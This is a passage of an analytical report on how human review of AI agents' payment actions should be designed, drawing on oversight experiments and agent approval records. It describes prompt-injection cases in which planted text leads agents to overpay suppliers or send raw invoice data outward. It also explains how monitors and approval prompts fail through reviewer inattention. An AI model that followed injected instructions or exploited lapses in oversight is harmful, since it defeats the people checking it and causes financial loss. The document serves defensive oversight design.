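When blocking a payment costs more, the veto tier is the best choice over a much wider range of harm rates. If a blocked payment cost $500, perhaps because a supplier stops shipping, the veto tier would be best when between about one in 3,750 and one in 100 payments is harmful. Veto tiers therefore suit payments that are cheap to delay but expensive to block, such as a supplier payment queued several days early. A payment to an unknown account that nobody is waiting for should go behind a gate.

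### When the default changes how people review

The comparison assumes that reviewers respond equally often under both rules, but they know what happens if they don't respond. They probably respond more often at a gate, because a good payment stalls without their approval and someone complains. In a veto tier, a good payment is released even if no one reviews it, so there is no complaint to prompt them.

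People also have an economic reason to ignore requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why people skip privacy notices using the theory of rational inattention, which holds that people direct their attention where they expect the most benefit. The same reasoning applies to a treasurer who would find nothing wrong in 999 of every 1,000 payments.

More answers help only if reviewers read the requests. Approving a request unread at a gate has the same effect as not answering in a veto tier, because the payment goes out either way. Suppose reviewers leave 30% of requests unanswered in a veto tier and judge correctly whenever they read one. At p = 0.001, the unanswered requests cost $15 per payment. Behind a gate, the same reviewers might leave 5% unanswered and approve another 25% without reading them, which would cost $13.50. The gate is slightly better, but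 its advantage would disappear if reviewers stopped reading another 3% of requests and approved those too.

### More payments, fewer real reviews

q also depends on how many payments are in the queue. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that approval prompts can be too frequent, too technical or too late, and that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegation.

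The $5 review cost covers six minutes of a treasurer's time at $50 an hour. If she has one hour a day, she can check ten payments properly. If the queue holds ten $50,000 payments and she catches every harmful one, her checks save $500 a day on average. The window costs about $72, so the company gains about $428.

If there are also ninety payments of $500 with the same chance of harm, and she picks ten of the hundred at random, she checks one large payment and nine small ones on average, which saves only $54.50. Review, delays and mistaken vetoes cost about $252, so the window now loses nearly $200 a day. Checking the large payments first would restore the $500 saving, but unnecessary delays to the small ones would still reduce the gain to about $248. The small payments should go out immediately, subject to an aggregate limit.

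*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also models how much to review. If u is the share of actions that nobody reviews and h is the expected harm from one of them, the average cost in the notation used here is

T(u) = r(1 − u) + hu(1 + βu).

The term β measures how errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. Without it, the company should review everything when the harm h exceeds the review cost r, and nothing when h is below r. Adding β means the best share of actions to leave unreviewed can fall in between, at u = (r − h)/(2βh). For β = 1.5, the model leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when harm is about 0.3 times the review cost, but only 8% when it is 0.8 times. The book presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate.

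With r = $5 and p = 0.001, the same formula would give no review for payments below $1,250, review of a share of payments between $1,250 and $5,000, and review of all payments above $5,000. These thresholds are lower than the earlier ones because the model assumes that review catches every error and causes no delay.

An agent can repeat one mistake many times. In the book's example, an attacker's text on a supplier's web page leads a purchasing agent to ignore a rival supplier. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. Each order can be up to 50,000 rupees, so the excess is at most about 8,300 rupees per order and 333,000 rupees over all forty. A reviewer who stopped the first order and found the cause would prevent the whole loss. L should therefore include the repeats that a veto would prevent as well as the payment under review.

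### Risk that rises after an error

The chance of harm may also change from day to day. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model AI errors with a Hawkes process, in which every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. In its simplest form,

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tⱼ),

where λ(t) is the current error rate, μ the normal rate, tⱼ the time of an earlier error, and φ an effect that fades over time.

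Exploratory analyses of two datasets tested whether past errors help predict later ones. One dataset had 163 coding-agent sessions, and the other had 950 test runs with 9,017 scored decisions, of which 270 were failures. In both, a model that included past errors predicted errors in held-out data better than a matched model without them. The error labels in the coding sessions were provisional, and neither dataset came from treasury work.

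If payment agents behave similarly, a company should tighten its tiers for a while after an error. In the example above, an increase in p from 0.0001 to 0.001 would make an approval gate better than immediate execution. In simulations, Yan and colleagues' learned policy for switching between human and AI control did better than keeping either in control throughout. But they assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly, and they acknowledge that with slower detection, errors could accumulate before anyone takes over.

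### When an attacker responds to the review

Game theorists use inspection games to model how an attacker responds to review. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks someone who might gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

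An optimistic rollup, a type of blockchain service, has the same default as a veto tier. Its operator publishes batches of transactions, and each batch becomes final after a challenge period, usually seven days, unless someone proves it false. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models an operator who can steal an amount z but loses a deposit s if caught. A checker pays x to inspect a batch and receives half the deposit if it finds fraud.

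If the operator is always honest, checking never pays, so the checker stops. If nobody checks, the operator steals. Honest operation with constant checking is therefore not stable. In equilibrium, both sides vary their behaviour so that neither can gain by changing it. The checker is indifferent when the chance of fraud times s/2 equals x, and the operator is indifferent when stealing pays nothing on average:

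chance of fraud = 2x/s, chance of a check = z/(z + s).

With Landis's values, z = 24s and x = s/24, the operator cheats in one batch out of 12 and the checker inspects 24 out of 25. In Landis's worked example, the operator is instead honest in 67 batches out of 96, but the checker would then do better by always checking, so this isn't an equilibrium. The correction doesn't affect the main conclusion that honesty and full checking can't last.

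In this solution, the chance of fraud depends on the checker's costs and rewards. If a heavier penalty for the operator isn't passed on to the checker, it only reduces checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI oversight and calls it the "paradox of penalties". For a treasury, this suggests making checks cheaper or rewarding people who find fraud would help more than harsher punishment. It also means a low fraud rate measured while reviewers were attentive may not last once they relax.

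The operator has a deposit to lose, but a foreign thief with stolen credentials may have almost nothing at stake. As the stake s approaches zero, the chance of a check needed to deter fraud approaches one. Occasional checks can deter an employee who fears losing her job, but not this thief, so the review has to catch the fraudulent payment itself.

An attacker can also choose when to act. Suppose q is 0.8 on weekdays and 0.05 at weekends, and 90% of payments go out on weekdays. The average q is 0.725, well above the break-even of 0.14, but the attacker will choose the weekend, when q is below break-even. The formula should therefore use q at the time an attacker would choose.

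If a thief keeps payments just below the threshold, the company can review a random share of the smaller payments so that none is certain to escape. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that random inspection is sometimes better for the person delegating the work than a fixed inspection rule.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Landis considers several ways to keep checkers interested when fraud is rare. The system could force random checks, insert deliberate mistakes, or hide rewards that only a careful checker would find. A hidden reward makes checking worthwhile even if the operator is honest, provided the reward's average value is at least the cost of the check.

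*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) analyzes a version with penalties. The rollup selects a checker at random, who must submit two values that only someone who had processed the transactions would know. A checker who misses the deadline loses part of a deposit. In Lee's model, all checkers stay attentive even if tests occur in under 1% of periods and penalties are below $1,000. This result assumes that checkers respond rationally to money and all face the same costs.

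A company could put fake invoices in its review queue and block their payment. If fake invoices made up 1% of the queue and each check took $5 worth of a reviewer's effort, the penalty for missing one would have to be at least $500 to make skipping checks unprofitable. Few employers would fine a reviewer that much, but a record of missed tests could count in a performance review. The tests would also give the company a direct estimate of q.

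A useful test has a question that the reviewer can answer only by doing the check. Clicking "reviewed" is little evidence of a check, so the system could ask for the last four digits of the account number that the supplier confirmed by telephone.

### How long the window should be

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants to detect violations with high probability and as soon as possible. In a payment queue, speed matters because a correct objection at 8:01 p.m. is worthless if the payment left at 8:00. The chance of a timely veto is therefore a function of the window's length w:

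q(w) = s × Pr(time to notice + reach + understand + act ≤ w).

In this formula, s is the chance that a reviewer who gets to the payment in time makes the right decision. The four times are how long it takes to notice that the payment needs attention, reach someone with the power to stop it, understand what is wrong and cancel it. In a delayed tier, noticing depends on an alarm or a chance look at the queue.

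The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses the condition as P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. In his example, a jewellery shop has an alarm but no effective barrier, and the police arrive 121 seconds after the robbery starts, so a thief who needs less time gets away. In a payment queue, the delay provides the protection time.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text on guarding nuclear sites, counts detection only if it leaves enough time to respond. If reviewers need 45 minutes and the payment leaves at 8 p.m., an alarm is useful only if it comes by 7:15. The text also rates a site by its most vulnerable path, which supports using the weekend value of q rather than the average.

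Response times vary, so a company can only estimate the chance that someone will finish in time. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* calculates the corresponding chance that guards will arrive before an intruder finishes. It represents uncertain times with a normal distribution.

The same approach works for the $50,000 payments. Assume the four times total 90 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 45 minutes, and that reviewers who finish in time are right in 80% of cases. Delay costs 50 cents an hour, and the other values are unchanged.

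| Window | q | Cost of delay | Average gain per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.04 | $0.13 | −$3.41 |
| 1 hour | 0.20 | $0.50 | $4.40 |
| 4 hours | 0.80 | $2.00 | $32.79 |
| 24 hours | 0.80 | $12.00 | $22.81 |

The 15-minute window is worse than no window, because the company pays for reviews that nearly always finish too late. The best length is about three and a half hours, after which each extra minute of delay costs more than it saves.

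These figures don't apply at weekends. A four-hour window for an invoice queued at 4 p.m. on Friday closes while everyone is at home. If the timer counted only working hours, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., the payment would go out at noon on Monday. The delay would cost $34, but q would be 0.8 again, so the company would gain slightly less than a dollar on average. Hiring a weekend reviewer would be worthwhile only if enough large payments needed review.

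Blockchain research studies a similar problem of how long to wait. *ADESS* (2023) describes a seller who waits for further blocks before handing over goods. Waiting makes it harder for the buyer to reverse the payment but reduces the value of the sale. *ADESS* credits Guo and Ren (2022) with formally proving this trade-off. Waiting itself adds security on such a blockchain because an attacker has to redo more computation, whereas a delay in a company's payment queue helps only if someone looks at the queue.

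The length of the delay should also depend on how much there is to check. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) explains that rollup checkers need enough time to rerun every transaction and raise a challenge, so the appropriate window depends on how much computation a batch can contain. Similarly, a delay long enough to review five invoices may be too short when an agent submits a hundred at once.

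### Losses that grow until someone stops them

The break-even formula treats a harmful payment as a single loss that either happens or doesn't. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, model attacks that continue until someone intervenes. They study emergency powers on blockchains, such as pausing a system or freezing an account. For a design m, the expected cost is

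ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m)).

The sum is over incident types h. Pr[h] is the probability of an incident, DamageRate(h) is the loss per unit of time, and Time(m) is how long design m takes to contain the incident. BlastRate(m) is the cost of disrupting innocent users. CentralizationCost(m) is the cost of giving someone the power to intervene, which the system bears even if nobody uses that power.

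Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a theft that drains $1,000 a minute, and that freezing its payments causes $20,000 of disruption. If one person can freeze them within 10 minutes, the expected annual cost is 0.05 × ($10,000 + $20,000) = $1,500. If two people have to agree and need an hour, it is $4,000. Letting one person freeze payments is better unless it adds more than $2,500 a year in expected losses from other risks, such as a malicious or panicked freeze. These risks are smaller if the person is a guardian who can stop payments but not start them.

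The model sets no limit on total loss, although an account can run out of money or reach an aggregate limit. It also assigns the same disruption cost however long a pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that the shock comes mainly from the scope of a pause, but a treasury might barely notice a one-hour freeze and miss payroll during a three-day one. They acknowledge that the costs of disruption and centralisation are hard to measure, and that negotiation or police action can decide the outcome. The model covers only responses after an attack begins, not checks before execution.

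The break-even formula leaves out the ongoing risk of giving someone a veto and the further payments a thief might send. Using a single value for L can also mislead, because a few very large thefts account for most of the losses in Elem and Talmon's incident data. An average from several years without such a theft could be far too low.

The two models fit together if a thief submits a steady stream of payments and someone eventually freezes the whole queue. Let g be the amount submitted per hour, D the time until someone detects the theft, and R the containment time. With a window of w hours on every payment, the loss is

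g × max(0, D + R − w).

If a thief submits $10,000 in payments an hour and payments are frozen after six hours, the loss is $60,000 with no delay and $20,000 with a four-hour delay. A delay longer than six hours prevents the loss completely, as Schwartau's condition implies. But if the thief submits the whole $60,000 in the first minute, a four-hour delay does not reduce the loss, because every payment goes out two hours before the freeze. Only an aggregate limit would then reduce it.

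## What experiments show about people who review automated decisions

The formula for the length of the window includes s, the chance that a reviewer who gets to a payment in time decides correctly. The worked example assumed that s was 0.8. Experiments in which people supervise AI agents suggest a lower figure, between about 0.4 and 0.75. Most of these experiments require an answer to every request, as an approval gate does, so they can't show how many reviewers would stay silent in a veto tier.

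### How often people notice an agent's mistake

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation close to treasury work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

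Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to review 12 requests like this, half of them malicious. With an ordinary approval prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth interface had the same facts as the log but briefly stated the consequence above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who used it approved 24.2%.

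The benefit of this last change is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Volunteers also became slightly stricter with good requests, approving 91.7% of them with the ordinary prompt and 85.8% with the stated consequence. In the break-even formula, moving from the first interface to the fourth raises q from 0.45 to 0.76 and f from 0.08 to 0.14. With the earlier example values, the better catch rate saves another $15 per payment, and the extra mistaken vetoes cost about $1. If blocking a good payment cost $500 instead of $20, the extra vetoes would cost $29 per payment, more than the $15 saved.

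Some participants in these experiments approve actions because they like them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Approval ranged from 20.6% for a public post that the user was travelling to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. In a treasury, company policy determines what is authorised, so a reviewer's own taste should matter less.

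Errors that pass every automatic check are harder to find. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed all the available tests, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, even though they knew from the start that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A treasurer reviewing a false invoice with a valid purchase order number and a working bank account would be in a similar position.

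In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked employees of a large technology company whether answers from a web-browsing agent were correct. In the last of their three studies, 12 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers shown with the agent's standard display and 13 of the 24 shown with an improved one.

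| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of actions with a hidden fault | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 33% | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 12 | 50% | 54% |

All these rates are well above the break-even q of 0.14 in the earlier example. But the participants always looked at the request, and the faults were hundreds of times more common than harmful payments are in that example (one in 1,000).

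### Plans, summaries and highlighted evidence

The improved display in the last study listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with each requirement marked as met or not and linked to the evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the counts imply that this came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers. They found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 before.

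One possible reason is that the display showed a green tick wherever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if it hadn't. A payment request with a tick beside "supplier verified" would have the same weakness if the agent supplied the tick. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the facts from a separate recorder that does not use the agent's account.

A description of the agent's steps can mislead people too. In an earlier study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary with 12 people, most of whom had taken part in their first study. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a cited text summary and 65% with the list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The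 process of an agent that follows a poisoned invoice would probably look reasonable too.

Supervising an automated agent can narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people either used websites themselves or watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, using them. The sites contained manipulative designs such as pre-ticked consent boxes. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its results table shows improvement in ten, no difference in four and worse results in two. Operator had also avoided more of these designs than the other agents tested, so some of the improvement may come from the agent rather than its supervisors. Several participants looked only at the items the agent selected, and participants overall reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone.

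The same participants nearly always checked an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. Otherwise they tended to accept what it did. This favours the veto tier over the delayed tier, since only the veto tier prompts a named person to decide, although the study didn't compare the two directly.

Having software block an action can sometimes work better than having it summarize the action for a reviewer. The monitor behind the fourth interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it blocked what it detected, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Violations that the monitor misses would also be missing from the reviewer's summary, so the monitor and the reviewer can both miss the same violation.

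### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: following wrong advice, and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. The second is more dangerous in a veto tier, where a payment goes out if the reviewer does nothing.

The bias is worse when correcting an error takes more effort. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Objecting to a payment usually takes more work than letting it through, because the reviewer may have to phone the supplier and explain the delay to a colleague.

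People may resist wrong advice better if they have already formed their own view. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification themselves before receiving advice. The study counted switching to follow wrong AI advice as automation bias, and the rate was no higher than 9.0% in either group. It didn't test whether people overlook problems that nobody flags. A treasury could still use the same order by having the reviewer look up the supplier's account number before seeing the one the agent proposes.

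### When harmful payments are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In laboratory searches where at most one trial in ten contains a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%.

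If the same increase applied to the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would miss about 97% of malicious requests, so q would be about 0.03 and the review window would lose money. The multiple may not apply to payment review, because searching an image differs from reading an invoice. But q could fall far below its laboratory value before a company noticed, because the company would see few harmful payments. Better agents could worsen the problem by making errors rarer.

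*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people who nearly always answer "nothing here" can get into the habit of pressing that button too quickly. This applies directly to approval buttons. In a veto tier, reviewers don't even have to press a button to let an action through.

Another cause of missed targets is mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their attention drifted. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

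### Fading attention and repeated prompts

Vigilance decline is the loss of attention during a long watch for something that seldom happens. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas medical images stay on the screen until the person moves on. A payment in a four-hour queue is more like a medical image, because a reviewer who loses concentration for a minute can still read the request, as long as she opens it before the window closes.

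Attention can also fade between requests. Dissanayake and colleagues mixed hidden faults with obvious ones that failed the tests. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, although a statistical difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Across all tasks, participants did no better after seeing an obvious fault than before. A company that wants more careful review after an error should have its software keep the stricter tier in force, because reviewers may relax after the next good payment.

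Habituation means that people respond less to a warning as they see it repeatedly. Yan's experiment offers an indirect test. One group received 18 approval prompts, and another received 10 because a model had already approved the other actions. If repetition had made people careless, the group with fewer prompts should have been stricter, but it approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the other group. However, sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average, too short to reproduce months of daily prompts.

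The evidence over longer periods is self-reported. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 70.1% of surveyed software practitioners reported paying close attention to permission requests. It also found that practitioners become less involved as their confidence in the agent grows, and one interviewee recalled, "I stopped caring". Since people in the coding experiment were confident even when they were wrong, the 70.1% figure shows little about how well the practitioners checked requests.

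Some people turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 80 to users approving every action automatically. The reports can't show how often automatic approval did no harm. A company can prevent reviewers from turning on automatic approval, but it can't as easily stop them from approving requests without reading them.

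Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. This group blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on every action. The comparison is limited because Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment, and that group saw only the actions its own rules had left open. The result still suggests that a treasury should decide in advance which actions it will never allow, because reviewers may later approve actions they had marked "ask".

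### Waiting with and without new information

A cooling-off period delays a payment or purchase. The delay may help because the person reconsiders or because new information arrives. None of the experiments described here held a real payment for hours, so they separate these two effects only indirectly.

Giving reviewers information seems to help more than slowing them down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and that forcing them to answer more slowly didn't work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a one-sentence statement of the consequence took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 39 for those who saw the log, and did at least as well at spotting malicious requests. Most of the improvement over the ordinary prompt came from the added information,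 though reading it also took longer.

A four-hour window is most useful if new information arrives during it. The supplier might return a call, or a colleague might find that the purchase order doesn't exist. Otherwise, a treasurer who reads a request at 4 p.m. and sees nothing wrong has little reason to open it again at 7 p.m. A bank customer being pressured by a fraudster on the phone may benefit from the wait alone, because the pressure has time to ease. So trials with such customers could make a delay look more useful than it would be for treasury staff.

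### Planted errors, second reviewers and written reasons

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods to help people detect rare targets, and only one improved detection. That method was to insert short periods in which targets were common and tell people whether each answer was right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread planted targets through the task instead. This also reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target they had planted. People had learned to look for the features of the planted targets, and eye tracking showed that they did not inspect more items. Fake invoices with altered account numbers would probably teach reviewers to check account numbers but do little to help them catch duplicate invoices. Estimates of q based on these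 fakes would also be too high for any kind of fraud the company hadn't planted.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, reports that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved. For finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting harmless but incorrect actions, intercepting them before they execute, and measuring how many of them reviewers catch. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the paper would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. The proposal comes without trial results.

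Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. Landis considered hidden rewards for checkers, and this finding supports that idea.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Having two people search together was another of the seven remedies that failed. With the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, one reviewer missed 24% of malicious requests. Two fully independent reviewers would both miss only about 6%, but if either could veto a payment, they would also block about 26% of good ones. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the second adds much less. To avoid this, the treasurer could check the supplier's account while the controller checks the purchase order.

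The case for requiring a written reason is weaker. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to explain every answer, but still accepted 11 of 24 wrong ones with each display. The researchers didn't test the same task without explanations. The data-labelling experiment suggests a risk in requiring reasons only for objections, since this makes objecting more work. A system that requires reasons for objections should also require them for approvals.

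### How treasury staff differ from participants

Treasury staff should do better than these participants in some respects, because they are answerable for their decisions and know which suppliers the company uses. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no bias in four. All four used experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. Five of the nine studies with bias used online workers who had no stake in the task.

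Reviewers' knowledge of the work seems to matter more than their experience with AI agents. In the coding experiment, participants who rated themselves as beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Training does less to keep people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

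Treasury staff also have other work, while most participants only had to review. The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to office conditions, with 12 people each supervising three tasks at once. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One participant said it was hard to go back after missing a step.

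## What approval records of AI agents show

Companies that sell AI agents have records of what people do over months of ordinary work, whereas experiments on reviewers usually last minutes or hours. Nearly all the published records come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. These records are better evidence of how people treat approval requests in general than of how a treasurer would treat a payment.

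### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

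Both figures can rise because people change how they supervise. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it starts, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns approval off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. In effect, they replace an approval gate with an immediate tier and the ability to interrupt.

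This change probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If all sessions had the same number of turns, the change alone would produce the two averages only if users interrupted about 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval. The post doesn't report these rates, but such a wide gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

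Users usually interrupt an agent for reasons other than vetoing a harmful action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns but objected to the finished result after about 46% of prompts, or roughly ten objections for every interruption. Programmers can work this way because they can usually undo an edit, which a treasurer can't do with a settled FedNow payment.

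The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The programmers in the second study were early adopters, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, a treasury shouldn't rely on an agent to flag its own doubtful payments.

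Anthropic also cautions that the shift towards watching may be slower outside software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort.

### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but gives no sample size or period. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic puts the rate at 97% and infers that many users approve by reflex.

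They may well do so, but the approval rate can't prove it. In the notation of the break-even formula, with p the chance of harm, q the catch rate and f the rate of mistaken refusals,

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − q).

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, as in the earlier example, reviewers who stop 90% of harmful payments approve 98.91% of all payments, and reviewers who stop none approve 99.00%. The two groups would look the same in most reports. If the second group started refusing 5% of good payments, its approval rate would fall to about 95%, and it would look more careful without stopping any harmful payments. To judge the reviewers, a company needs the share of harmful payments they approved, which is 1 − q.

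A reviewer can approve most requests and still be selective. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. The model approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests but denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. According to the post, users had approved the real requests, so the sample probably contained few that deserved refusal.

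Approval rates also depend on what people are asked to approve. In the August post, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with its separate steps. The 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach. A treasury could have the reviewer go over the agent's proposed payments for the week, with new payees at the top, before they enter the queue. None of these studies tested that arrangement on payments.

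The rate also leaves out people who have turned off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A treasury that exempts a supplier from review would likewise remove that supplier's payments from its approval statistics.

Frequent approval is weak evidence that people trust an action. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described skipping review under time pressure. If a payment system moved a supplier to the immediate tier because reviewers always approved its invoices, it might be relying on approvals given without review.

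### How many dangerous requests people approve

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment where nothing dangerous could run. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

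That rate is far below the 45% to 76% of malicious requests that volunteers caught in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half the requests were malicious. Each tester here saw one dangerous request among many ordinary ones, which is closer to a payment queue. In the earlier cost example, a q of 0.136 would save $6.80 per payment against costs of about $7.20, so the review window would lose money.

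Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this kind of decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start.

The experiment supported Anthropic's decision to make auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, the default for many customers. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands.

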